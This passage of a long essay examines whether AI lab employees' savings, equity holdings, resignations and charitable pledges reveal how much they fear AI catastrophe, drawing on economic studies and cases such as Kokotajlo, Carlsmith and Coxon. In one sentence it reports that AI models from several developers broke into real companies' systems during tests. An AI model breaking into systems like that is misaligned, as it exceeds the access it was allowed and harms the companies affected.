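Researchers could make a proper comparison by collecting lab employees' names from the labs' published papers and LinkedIn, then finding engineers of the same age and pay at other technology companies in the same cities. Property and mortgage records are public, as Cheng and colleagues showed. Savings records aren't, so participants would have to share their account statements, or the firms that run retirement plans would have to supply anonymous data.

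The sample needn't be huge. If engineers put an average of 12% of their salary into retirement accounts, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. New employees would be the most informative, because they have just chosen a contribution rate, while others may never have changed the one they started with.

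The result would still be ambiguous, because people who expect to become rich also save less. Suppose an engineer will earn $3 million after tax over the next decade and $1 million over the following one. She earns no interest, values spending equally in both decades and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of it. If she does not fear AI, she spends $2 million in each decade, saving $1 million in the first. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die before the second decade begins, she saves only about $780,000.

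A colleague with the same salary who has no fear of AI but expects an extra $444,000 in the second decade would also save about $780,000. If he expected an extra $2 million instead, he would save nothing. Many Anthropic employees have equity worth far more than that, so if a study found that they save less of their salaries than engineers elsewhere, their wealth would probably be the reason.

Comparing people within one lab would help. Researchers could match employees with similar salaries and equity, ask them privately about the chance of extinction, and see whether the more worried ones saved less. They could also compare different kinds of saving, since other beliefs about AI should affect these differently:

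| What the employee expects | Total saving | Saving in accounts locked until retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within 20 years | Lower | Lower |
| A fortune from her own equity | Lower | Little change, because of the tax advantages |
| Losing her job to AI | Higher | Little change, because she may need the money soon |
| AI profits going mainly to people who own assets | Higher | Higher |
| So much wealth that everyone has plenty | Lower | Lower |

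An employee who expects a fortune has more reason to use a locked account to reduce her tax bill than one who expects extinction. Researchers could therefore use these accounts to distinguish the two expectations even when total saving is the same. But the table predicts the same behaviour from someone who expects extinction and someone who expects plenty for everyone. Andrews and Farboodi's model also treats these two outcomes alike, because an extra dollar has no value to anyone in either. Researchers can't distinguish these two beliefs from financial records alone, so they would have to ask employees what they expect.

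## How equity pay affects what employees believe and say

Asking lab employees what they expect from AI is less informative if their stock has influenced their answers. An employee with $10 million in her employer's shares has a reason to believe that its work is safe, and a reason to keep quiet if she doesn't. If owning stock does make people calmer about AI, an observer can correctly infer from large holdings that the holders are calmer. But their calm is weaker evidence that AI is safe, because the stock partly caused it.

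### Why companies pay in stock

Stock is an expensive way to pay employees, because they value it at well below the market price when they can't diversify. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) examines three benefits that might make up for this. Stock could motivate employees to work harder, attract people who are optimistic about the company, or discourage employees from leaving.

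They took data on companies that gave options to most of their staff and calculated what would have to be true for grants of that size to make sense. The aim of motivating employees didn't explain the grants. A middle manager has little influence on the share price, and at many companies the extra pay she would need for bearing the risk was several orders of magnitude larger than the pay she would need for the extra effort.

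Optimism was a better explanation. A somewhat risk-averse employee who expected the stock to rise by about 25% a year would prefer the salary and options she received to a cash salary that cost her employer the same. Retention also fitted the data. An employee who leaves loses her unvested options, which tend to be worth most when the industry is booming and rivals are offering higher pay.

Companies may also pay in stock because they are short of cash. In a random sample of listed US companies, Oyer and Schaefer found that 62% of those with broad option plans had positive cash flow, compared with 93% of those without. But they point out that outside investors can usually bear the risk more cheaply than employees can. This explanation therefore also depends on optimism, because raising money from staff makes sense mainly if they are more optimistic than investors.

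Employees' optimism about their company's stock may be mistaken. In *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, Bergman and Jenter (2005) found that companies grant options widely when employees are likely to be too optimistic about the stock. A company can then pay less in total, as long as its employees prefer the options to shares they could buy themselves, or those shares are also overpriced.

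People who expect AI to transform the economy are probably the most willing to accept stock in an AI lab. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, they may also be more afraid of AI. Paying employees in equity could therefore leave a lab with a more worried workforce than paying them in cash would.

### What a stake signals about a company

In a standard economic model, the stake a founder keeps in her company is a costly signal of its quality. In one example, investors can't tell a company worth $100 million from one worth $50 million, but each founder knows which she has. Keeping 80% of either company exposes its founder to risk that she would pay $20 million to avoid. Investors value a company at $100 million if its founder keeps 80%, and at $50 million if she sells everything.

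The founder of the better company gets $20 million in cash and keeps shares worth $80 million. Subtracting $20 million for the risk of holding those shares leaves her with the equivalent of $80 million, which is more than the $50 million she would get by selling everything. If the founder of the worse company copied her, she would get $20 million in cash and shares really worth $40 million, or $40 million in total after the same deduction for risk. She does better by selling everything for $50 million, so investors can trust that a founder who keeps this large a stake has the better company.

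The founder's stake works as a signal only because the founder chooses how much to keep and keeping it is costly. An employee's grant is mostly her employer's choice, so it signals less than shares she bought or chose to keep after vesting. Investors in this model also learn only whether the company is worth $100 million, not whether its products are dangerous.

Accepting a job that pays partly in stock doesn't require much confidence even in the company's value. An engineer might turn down $600,000 a year in cash for a lab's offer of $400,000 in cash and $400,000 in stock. If she likes the two jobs equally apart from pay, the stock must be worth at least $200,000 to her, or half its stated value. She could think the lab has a substantial chance of failing and still accept. She could also accept while fearing extinction, since it would make savings from the other job as useless as the stock.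 If she wants the lab job because she hopes to make AI safer, she may accept it even if she considers the stock worthless.

### How pay changed loan officers' decisions

Researchers can test how money affects judgements of risk more easily in banking than at an AI lab, because they soon find out which loans failed. For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers assessed real small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed. Each session included four applications for loans that borrowers had repaid on schedule, one for a loan that had gone bad and one that the lender had rejected.

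Cole and colleagues randomly assigned the officers to different pay schemes. The amounts in the table are in rupees per application. A typical participant earned about 125 rupees an hour at the time.

| Scheme | Pay if an approved loan performs | Pay if an approved loan defaults | Pay for declining | Applications approved | Bad loans declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% | 28% |
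| Penalty for defaults | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69% | 39% |
| Bonus for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84% | 19% |

Under the baseline, an officer who cared only about money would approve any loan with more than a 50% chance of performing. The penalty raises that threshold to about 67%. With the volume bonus, she would approve everything, because declining earns nothing. The officers' decisions shifted in these directions as expected, but those on the volume bonus still declined 16% of applications, presumably because they cared about their reputations or about doing the job properly.

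The officers also rated each applicant's credit quality from 0 to 100. Their pay didn't depend on these ratings, so the ratings might show whether money had changed their beliefs as well as their decisions. The evidence that it changed their beliefs is much weaker. Cole and colleagues write in their introduction that volume bonuses inflated ratings by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, but their main estimate is 0.145, or about 2 points out of 100, and is just short of statistically significant by the usual standard. The effect almost disappeared after they adjusted for differences between individual officers and loans.

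Even a clear rise in the ratings wouldn't prove that the officers had deceived themselves. They might have checked the files less carefully and missed bad signs, or raised the ratings to justify loans they had already decided to approve.

Unlike a volume bonus, lab stock can lose value after a bad decision. A researcher whose shares would collapse after an accident has some reason to prevent one, as did the officers who paid a penalty for defaults. But if an accident makes her shares worthless, she loses the same amount of money on them whether it kills a hundred people or a million. Lab stock may also take years to pay out. When Cole and colleagues delayed the officers' performance pay by three months, the officers put less effort into checking applications, so distant rewards may influence people less than immediate ones.

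### Stock options and whistleblowing

Stock can give employees a reason to stay silent even if it doesn't change what they believe. In an accounting fraud, false profits hold up the share price, so an employee who exposes the fraud may destroy the value of her own options.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 663 companies whose shareholders had sued them over alleged false reporting between 1996 and 2011. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), the comparison group was all the other companies in a large database of executive pay that faced no such allegation. Posner (2016) gives the main averages:

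| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the alleged violation | 2.17% |
| Accused, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused, no employee blew the whistle | 2.44% during the violation |
| Accused, an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% during the violation |

The accused companies granted about 15% more equity during the alleged violation than before it. Call and colleagues suggest that managers may have wanted to discourage whistleblowing, but admit that they couldn't observe motives. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

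Company size could explain part of the gap in the last two rows. Oyer and Schaefer found that companies with broad option plans averaged about 970 employees, compared with roughly 10,000 at companies without them. Smaller companies tend to grant a larger percentage of their stock and have fewer people who might report a fraud. Employee optimism could also contribute. If false profits have made employees enthusiastic about the stock, managers can save money by paying them in options, without intending to silence anyone.

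*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) provides some evidence against that second explanation. It found that companies that increased ordinary employees' option pay also manipulated their reported earnings more, and that overpriced stock didn't account for the pattern. Most of the manipulation came from changes to business decisions, such as spending, rather than from accounting estimates. The association was weaker where monitoring was stricter, which suggests that outside scrutiny can limit the effect of equity pay.

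In an experiment for *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson told 211 participants that their stock options would vest either soon or much later and currently had either some value or none. Among participants whose options would vest soon, those with valuable options were more willing to report a fraud. Some may have wanted to protect the company before the damage grew, but others apparently planned to sell first. Half of the participants who held options in their real jobs said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud, although that would be illegal. The paper was still undergoing substantial revision, and people may behave differently when their own money is at stake.

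These studies suggest that stock can discourage some people from speaking, but they don't show how large the effect would be at an AI lab. Reporting a fraud tells investors something they didn't know, and the share price usually falls. A researcher who says publicly that AI could cause extinction is repeating a concern that Anthropic included in its prospectus, so she may not lower the value of her shares. Stock is more likely to deter a specific disclosure, such as evidence that a new model is too dangerous to release. A company can also make silence a condition of keeping equity. OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo to sign such an agreement when he left.

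### The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

The 2024 essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that labs should remove the conflict of interest that equity creates for employees who judge whether new models are safe. Nearly all of these employees receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. If a halt cut Anthropic's share price by 20%, an evaluator with the average employee's $44 million stake would lose almost $9 million.

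The best available comparison is with company accountants, who also have to report facts that their managers may not like. *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) found that companies with better-paid accounting staff tended to publish more accurate accounts, but that accounts tended to be less accurate where more of the staff's pay depended on results. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. According to *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (Murray, 2023), the study covered 384 US companies from 2000 to 2004. It doesn't prove that the form of pay caused the difference, since honest companies may prefer to pay accountants a fixed salary.

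A company worth over $1 trillion could afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of equity. Replacing $1 million a year in equity for each of 100 evaluators would cost $100 million a year, which is small relative to the company's value.

A more serious objection is that a stake makes an evaluator's warning more believable. If she recommends a halt that will cost her $9 million, her colleagues know that she means it. They may also trust her more if her pay is like theirs. The proposal's supporters can reply that a company should act on the evidence, whatever the evaluator stands to lose by presenting it. A good safety process would work that way, but executives under commercial pressure might well take a warning more seriously if it had cost the evaluator a lot of money.

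The objection holds for warnings, but it doesn't account for the value of silence as evidence. In the hypothetical example below, one model in ten is dangerous, and evaluators who own stock are more reluctant to raise an alarm.

| | Evaluators with stock | Evaluators paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models they warn about | 50% | 80% |
| Safe models they warn about by mistake | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a warning | 85% | 64% |
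| Chance that a model is dangerous after no warning | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Evaluators who hold stock give fewer warnings, but their warnings are more convincing. Out of 1,000 models, evaluators with stock would miss 50 dangerous ones, and evaluators paid in cash would miss 20 but raise 36 more false alarms. If a missed danger could kill people and a false alarm means a few months' delay, paying in cash is clearly better on these numbers.

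Changing evaluators' future pay wouldn't completely remove the conflict of interest. They would keep the stock they already own unless the company also required them to sell it. The executives who decide whether to heed a warning would still hold stock too. Even an evaluator paid in cash would still have friends, a career and perhaps a favourite charity that depended on the company's success.

### Joe Carlsmith's conflict of interest

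Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that AI would end "the entire future of the human species". He also said he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he believed the typical Anthropic employee was.

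Carlsmith said that owning equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He accepted the equity but planned to arrange his spending and financial commitments so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its stock lose its value. He acknowledged that some risk of bias would remain. He also agreed with Anthropic that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his work there, and said that losing the ability to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave.

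These precautions should help most with the fear of financial loss. Someone who needs her shares to pay a mortgage will find it harder to recommend a halt than someone who can live on savings. But a person who could easily afford to lose $20 million may still prefer to keep it. A commenter on the post made a similar point, asking why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity when his own work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe.

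An unnamed Anthropic employee said they couldn't recall ever thinking about their equity when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought colleagues and social surroundings distorted people's views far more. They also expected other employees to give much larger sums to causes this person cared about, so giving up their own equity would hardly reduce their interest in Anthropic's success. Another reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them, which is true, but the employee's point about social influence is also plausible. If it is right, paying evaluators in cash would remove only a small part of the bias.

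### Money and mission at Anthropic

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money ahead of the mission, and that large financial rewards could make it harder to retain people who are committed to it. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) also describes an Axios report that Anthropic had begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had said they wouldn't be happy.

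The interview question is a poor test of commitment, because candidates know which answer the company probably wants and lose nothing by giving it. Some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching. The candidate who admitted to caring about the stock may have been more honest than others who claimed not to. The answer also doesn't show how dangerous the candidate thinks AI is, since a person can believe that a halt is necessary and still be upset about losing a fortune.

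### Employees who were worried before they owned stock

Many AI researchers, including Amodei and Carlsmith, feared AI before they had any stock in a lab. This is good evidence against the claim that they invented the fear to promote their shares. It is weaker evidence against the claim that stock distorts their judgement, because stock would mostly tempt people to become less worried. An employee might have put the chance of extinction at 40% in 2020, before she owned any stock, and put it at 15% today. Her concern came first, but the stock might still have caused some of the drop, as might new evidence about AI or daily contact with optimistic colleagues.

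Carlsmith's published views are an unusually clear baseline for measuring such a change, though an imperfect one because he already owned shares in other companies that stood to gain from AI. Most engineers probably leave no comparable record before they take a job. If some people become calmer about AI risk after receiving stock, they also have less reason to discuss it in public, so the best-known cases may mislead us about how often this happens.

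A lab could test whether equity changes employees' beliefs by comparing people it hired a few months apart. A $1 million stock grant priced at Anthropic's February 2026 funding round would have been worth about $3.2 million at the November listing, while one priced at the May round would have been worth $1.4 million. New employees with similar jobs could therefore gain very different amounts mainly because of when they started. If Anthropic had asked them how worried they were about extinction when they joined and again a year later, it could see whether those who gained more had become less worried.

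## Employees who give up equity or give it away

Very few lab employees have given up equity they could have kept. Doing so is a costly signal, an action that shows a belief or trait because people without it wouldn't find the action worthwhile. A founder's large stake in her company can be such a signal. So can education, the example the economist Michael Spence used when he set out the idea in 1973. Employers can treat a degree as proof of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find studying so hard that the higher pay isn't worth it to them.

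Giving up equity is evidence that an employee fears a catastrophe only if people with that fear lose less by giving it up or gain more from doing so. The fear reduces the loss only a little. If an employee can't spend $2 million of stock for five years and sees a 20% risk of extinction in that time, the stock is worth about $1.6 million to her. It is worth $1.96 million to a colleague who puts the risk at 2%. That difference will rarely decide whether someone gives up the stock.

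The rewards of giving up equity differ much more between employees. An employee who thinks her employer is doing something terrible may gain a clear conscience, the freedom to warn people and some credibility when she does, while a contented colleague gains none of these. So the people who give up equity are mostly those with a strong objection to their employer, which may be about honesty or ethics rather than the probability of catastrophe.

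Suppose half of a lab's 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophe, and five of the worried employees and one of the others give up equity. An observer who sees an employee give up equity should put the chance that the employee is worried at 83%, up from 50%. Seeing an employee keep their equity should lower that chance only from 50% to 49.8%, because 994 of the 1,000 keep theirs.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

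Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI then asked him to sign an exit agreement.

In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose equity that had already vested. The employee had to give up legal claims against the company, avoid disparaging it in ways likely to harm its reputation, and keep the terms secret forever from everyone except close family, a lawyer, a tax adviser and an accountant. There were exceptions for legal duties and some labour rights. In return, the employee received only permission to keep equity they had already earned, and OpenAI could take it back if it proved a breach.

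*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story for Vox in May 2024. Piper explained that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. She later found that most of the former employees had given in and signed. Until then, outsiders could easily have mistaken their silence for contentment, since people who had signed weren't allowed to explain it.

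Kokotajlo refused, with about $2 million in equity at stake, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's wealth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000 or less. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said that he and his wife had thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more.

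In the end Kokotajlo kept both his vested equity and his freedom to criticise OpenAI. After Piper's first report, Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, although Gizmodo reported that leaked documents appeared to contradict him. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also released them from their promises not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

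Despite this reversal, his refusal is still as strong a signal, because the signal depends on the loss he expected when he decided. Even if he saw only a 50% chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat, he accepted an expected loss of $1 million, far more than the rest of his family's savings.

It is less clear which belief the refusal reveals. Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical. He also wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. His willingness to give up $2 million is better evidence of how much he valued that freedom than of how likely he thought a catastrophe was. The two are related, since someone who expects to need the freedom to warn people will value it more. His resignation is better evidence of what he thought about AI, but resigning cost him only his salary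 and unvested equity.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, also refused to sign. He says OpenAI fired him shortly before equity worth almost $1 million would have vested, and offered to let him have it if he signed. His main complaint was about the company's defences against spies, and thezvi was struck by how little he said about extinction in explaining it. He made much the same sacrifice as Kokotajlo was prepared to make, but over a different complaint.

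### Jacob Coxon's two kinds of equity

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before any equity vests. He gave up his whole grant, but waiting another two months would have secured only the first part of it. For example, a hypothetical $4 million grant vesting evenly over four years would have given him $500,000, an eighth of the total, after six months.

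Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but fear of extinction alone doesn't explain why he left in September. He could have waited until November, collected the money and still had almost as much time to warn people. Leaving earlier makes more sense if he was unwilling to contribute any longer, or if he thought people were especially likely to listen. At the time, Anthropic was about to go public, and AI models from several developers had recently broken into real companies' systems during tests.

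He may also have wanted to leave without a stake. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. His decision is strong evidence against the marketing argument, at least for him and Anthropic's stock. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had mostly worked for years and presumably left with vested shares, so they gave up less equity by leaving.

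His sacrifice looks smaller, though, because he had spent only a short time at Anthropic earning the stock and still had equity in OpenAI, whereas Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned. Giving up $500,000 is much easier for someone with several million dollars elsewhere than for someone with modest savings.

A sceptic can also say that Coxon still profits from talk of powerful AI, because it might raise the value of his OpenAI stock. But his criticism of OpenAI makes him an unlikely promoter of that stock. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, quotes him as saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He was less critical of people at Anthropic, who he thought understood the risks but were caught in a race.

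Coxon's OpenAI equity does not show that he trusts the company either. Former employees can sell only when OpenAI arranges or permits a sale. If Coxon joined in about 2023, little of his stock could have met the two-year rule for the October 2025 tender. Ho, another former researcher, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested OpenAI stock was locked up, made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth and was causing him stress.

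Someone who knew only about Coxon's Anthropic equity would probably conclude that he was frightened of AI, while someone who knew only about his OpenAI equity might conclude that he wasn't. His beliefs about AI were the same in both cases, but he could give up the Anthropic grant simply by resigning, whereas his OpenAI stock had already vested.

Coxon's decision has more to do with the danger of AI than Kokotajlo's does. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure of the race to make companies cut corners. Kokotajlo refused to sign because of something OpenAI was already doing to its staff. Coxon's decision is still poor evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is, because a person might resign over a 5% chance as readily as over a 50% chance.

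### Worried employees who stay

Coxon's post announcing his resignation drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios. An equally worried colleague who went to work as usual that day would have attracted no attention. Judging a lab's mood by its resignations therefore leaves out most of the people who are worried.

Some worried employees speak up without leaving. Like Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, backed Coxon in public and kept his job. Marks wrote, from his own impression rather than a survey, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff tend to own more equity, so one would expect the opposite if larger stakes went with less concern. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Signing a letter takes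 little sacrifice, and a signatory needn't expect extinction, but hardly any of these people have publicly given up equity.

Those who stay often have reasons to keep quiet. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees signed a letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn people about. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that lab staff had always been free to discuss the probability of doom in public as long as they kept confidential information secret, and that they did so constantly.

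A worried employee may stay because she thinks she can make the lab safer, or because somebody less careful would replace her. She may also want to keep her equity so she can donate it. Unvested stock that she gives up goes back to the company, but if she keeps $2 million of stock until she can sell it, she can spend the money on safety research. After Kokotajlo's refusal, people who admired it still debated whether his freedom to speak would do more good than the donations he could have made. But an employee who isn't worried and simply enjoys her job can give the same reasons for staying, so they are weak evidence of what she believes.

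Resignations also change the mix of beliefs among the employees who remain. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term AI risks had left within several months, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. If 20 of the original 30 had been seriously worried, and 12 of them left along with two of the other 10, the worried share would have fallen from 67% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. An outsider who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that the rising value of their stock had made employees less worried.

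### Pledges and matched donations at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth about $112 billion at the IPO price. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

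If all seven founders keep their word, they will still have about $28 billion in total, or $4 billion each on average. Breaking a public promise would damage their reputations, so they have a reason to keep it. But the pledges don't reveal much about what the founders expect from AI. A founder might make the pledge out of generosity while being sure that AI is safe, or out of fear that nobody will survive to spend the money.

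Employees have a stronger incentive to give because Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity with its own stock, at three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. About half the workforce takes part. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion in stock at $95 a share. Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match. If half of the 5,300 employees made the pledges, the average pledge is nearly $9 million, though a few very large pledges probably account for much of the total.

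The match gives an employee who wants to support a charity a strong reason not to sell. If she gives $100 of stock under the three-for-one match, the charity gets $400 of stock, compared with at most $100 if she sells the shares and donates the proceeds. She should therefore keep the shares for the charity unless she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that they will become worthless before it can sell them. Even under the one-for-one match, the threshold is 50%. Hardly any realistic fear of an AI accident implies a chance that high, so pledged stock is very poor evidence that its owner feels safe.

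Some employees have made more binding commitments than the founders. The unnamed Anthropic employee who commented on Joe Carlsmith's equity had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their own equity to charity, the most that the match covered. This employee later wondered whether the pledge was a mistake, because political donations might do more good and the match doesn't apply to them. They had also considered irrevocably committing all their equity, mainly so that at least one employee would visibly have no financial bias. That would have been a costly signal of independence more than of fear about catastrophic risk.

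### Donor-advised funds and the timing of gifts

Many of these gifts will pass through donor-advised funds. A donor puts money or shares into an account run by a charitable sponsor, usually takes a tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The donor can't take the money back. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

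Putting shares into a fund is a firmer commitment than a revocable pledge, but the money may not be spent soon, because US law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything each year. An employee might give away $5 million of stock in 2026 and leave all of it in the fund until 2040. That would show she was willing to part with the money, but it would also suggest she didn't expect a catastrophe soon, unless she had a reason to wait.

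Once the shares are in the fund, the sponsor can sell them without paying capital gains tax, so tax is no longer a reason to keep them. If the donor is free to request a sale but leaves everything in AI stock, that is a more deliberate choice than keeping the shares in her own account was. However, it reflects what she wants for her charities, and not necessarily what she wants for herself.

An OpenAI employee can have different reasons for using one of these funds. If the company approves, she can donate shares beyond those she is allowed to sell. Suppose she sold $30 million of stock in the October 2025 tender, the maximum allowed, and had no other income. US donors can generally deduct gifts of appreciated shares to such a fund up to 30% of their income for the year, so giving $9 million of shares that year could save her about $1.8 million in federal tax at the 20% rate. Her 2025 tax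 bill would be enough to explain why she gave then and not in 2028, whatever she thought about AI.

The evidence on which causes lab employees give to is mostly anecdotal so far. Charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for donations from Anthropic's staff, but the lock-up still covers most of the employees' shares. *What do we know about AI company employee giving?* repeats a rumour that many lab employees give mainly to causes other than reducing AI risk. The post came from someone who was raising money for a nonprofit and wanted more of the donations to go to AI risk, so it isn't neutral. It also gives no figures.

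Even if the rumour is true, these donors may still be worried about AI. An employee could think that AI safety groups already have more money than they can use well, or that her own work is her contribution to safety and her donations should go elsewhere. Some gifts also help people much sooner than others. Paying for malaria treatment this year helps people before any catastrophe in 2031, while a university endowment does most of its good later. The Treasury secretary said in November that at least one Anthropic founder plans to donate to a US government programme of savings accounts for children. That gift makes most sense if the children live to use the money, but a founder who sees a 25% risk of extinction still thinks they probably will.

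The same post argues that employees who expect rapid progress should give quickly, and should borrow against their equity if they can't sell it. One reader replied that OpenAI doesn't let its staff borrow against their stock. So an employee's delay is evidence of what she believes only after the lock-up ends and she has had a chance to give.

### Mission hedging

Some donors might hold AI stock because they worry about fast AI progress. This strategy, called mission hedging, means investing in whatever will pay most when one's cause most needs money. The usual example is a climate charity that owns shares in oil companies. If the world burns more oil than expected, the damage is worse, but the charity has more money to address it.

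Suppose a donor has $10 million to invest for five years before giving it to AI safety groups. She thinks there is a 30% chance of fast progress, in which case her donations would do five times as much good per dollar.

| | Fast progress (30%) | Slow progress (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if she holds AI stock | $20 million | $5 million | $9.5 million |
| Value if she holds a diversified fund | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
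| Units of good done per $1 million | 5 | 1 | |
| Good done with AI stock | 100 | 5 | 33.5 |
| Good done with the diversified fund | 60 | 12 | 26.4 |

She expects to lose money on the AI stock, but it does 27% more good on average because it pays out when each dollar matters most. A less worried donor who put the chance of fast progress at 10% should sell, because the AI stock would do 14.5 units of good and the fund 16.8. With these numbers, a donor should hold AI stock only if she thinks the chance of fast progress is above about 15%. If two otherwise identical donors choose differently, the more worried one keeps the shares.

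*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* identifies AI safety as one of the two most promising uses of mission hedging, but only if donors can find an investment that gains value as the problem worsens and are confident they have chosen the right cause. A donor who might switch to global health in three years would do better to seek the highest return.

An Anthropic employee's own stock may fail the first of these conditions, because AI could advance very fast while a rival takes the profits. If that had a 50% chance of happening in the fast scenario and cut the value of her shares to $5 million, the good she could expect to do would drop from 33.5 units to about 22, less than with the diversified fund. A mix of several AI companies would be a better hedge, so a mission hedger at Anthropic should want to swap some of her shares for shares in its competitors. AI stocks also swing more than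 the market. If both had the same average yearly return but AI stocks were twice as volatile (a standard deviation of 30% against 15%), an AI portfolio would typically grow about 1.6% a year when a market portfolio grew 5%.

A more serious problem is that thousands of lab employees own the same stock and many of them support the same causes. If AI companies boom, safety groups may receive billions of dollars from these people, and each additional donation will then achieve much less. In the example, the diversified fund is the better choice if a dollar does less than about twice as much good in the fast scenario as in the slow one. A donor who expects her colleagues to become rich and generous should probably hold less AI stock than they do.

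Training researchers and testing ideas takes years, so money donated at the peak of a boom may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. A donor who expects this should sell and give now. Others object that holding equity to donate later creates the same conflict of interest as equity pay, because even a donor who would spend none of the money on herself could lose her charitable budget if AI development were halted.

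Mission hedging is also a convenient excuse. Anyone who likes owning Anthropic stock can call it a hedge against disaster, and nobody can disprove that from the holding alone. What they do with the stock is better evidence of what they believe. Suppose two employees each own $20 million of vested shares and say they are holding them for AI safety. One has put half of hers irrevocably into a donor-advised fund, has already made grants to safety researchers, and has written down the conditions under which she will sell the rest and give away the proceeds. The other has made a revocable pledge with no date or cause. Only the first has spent money in a way that would make little sense if she weren't worried about AI risk.
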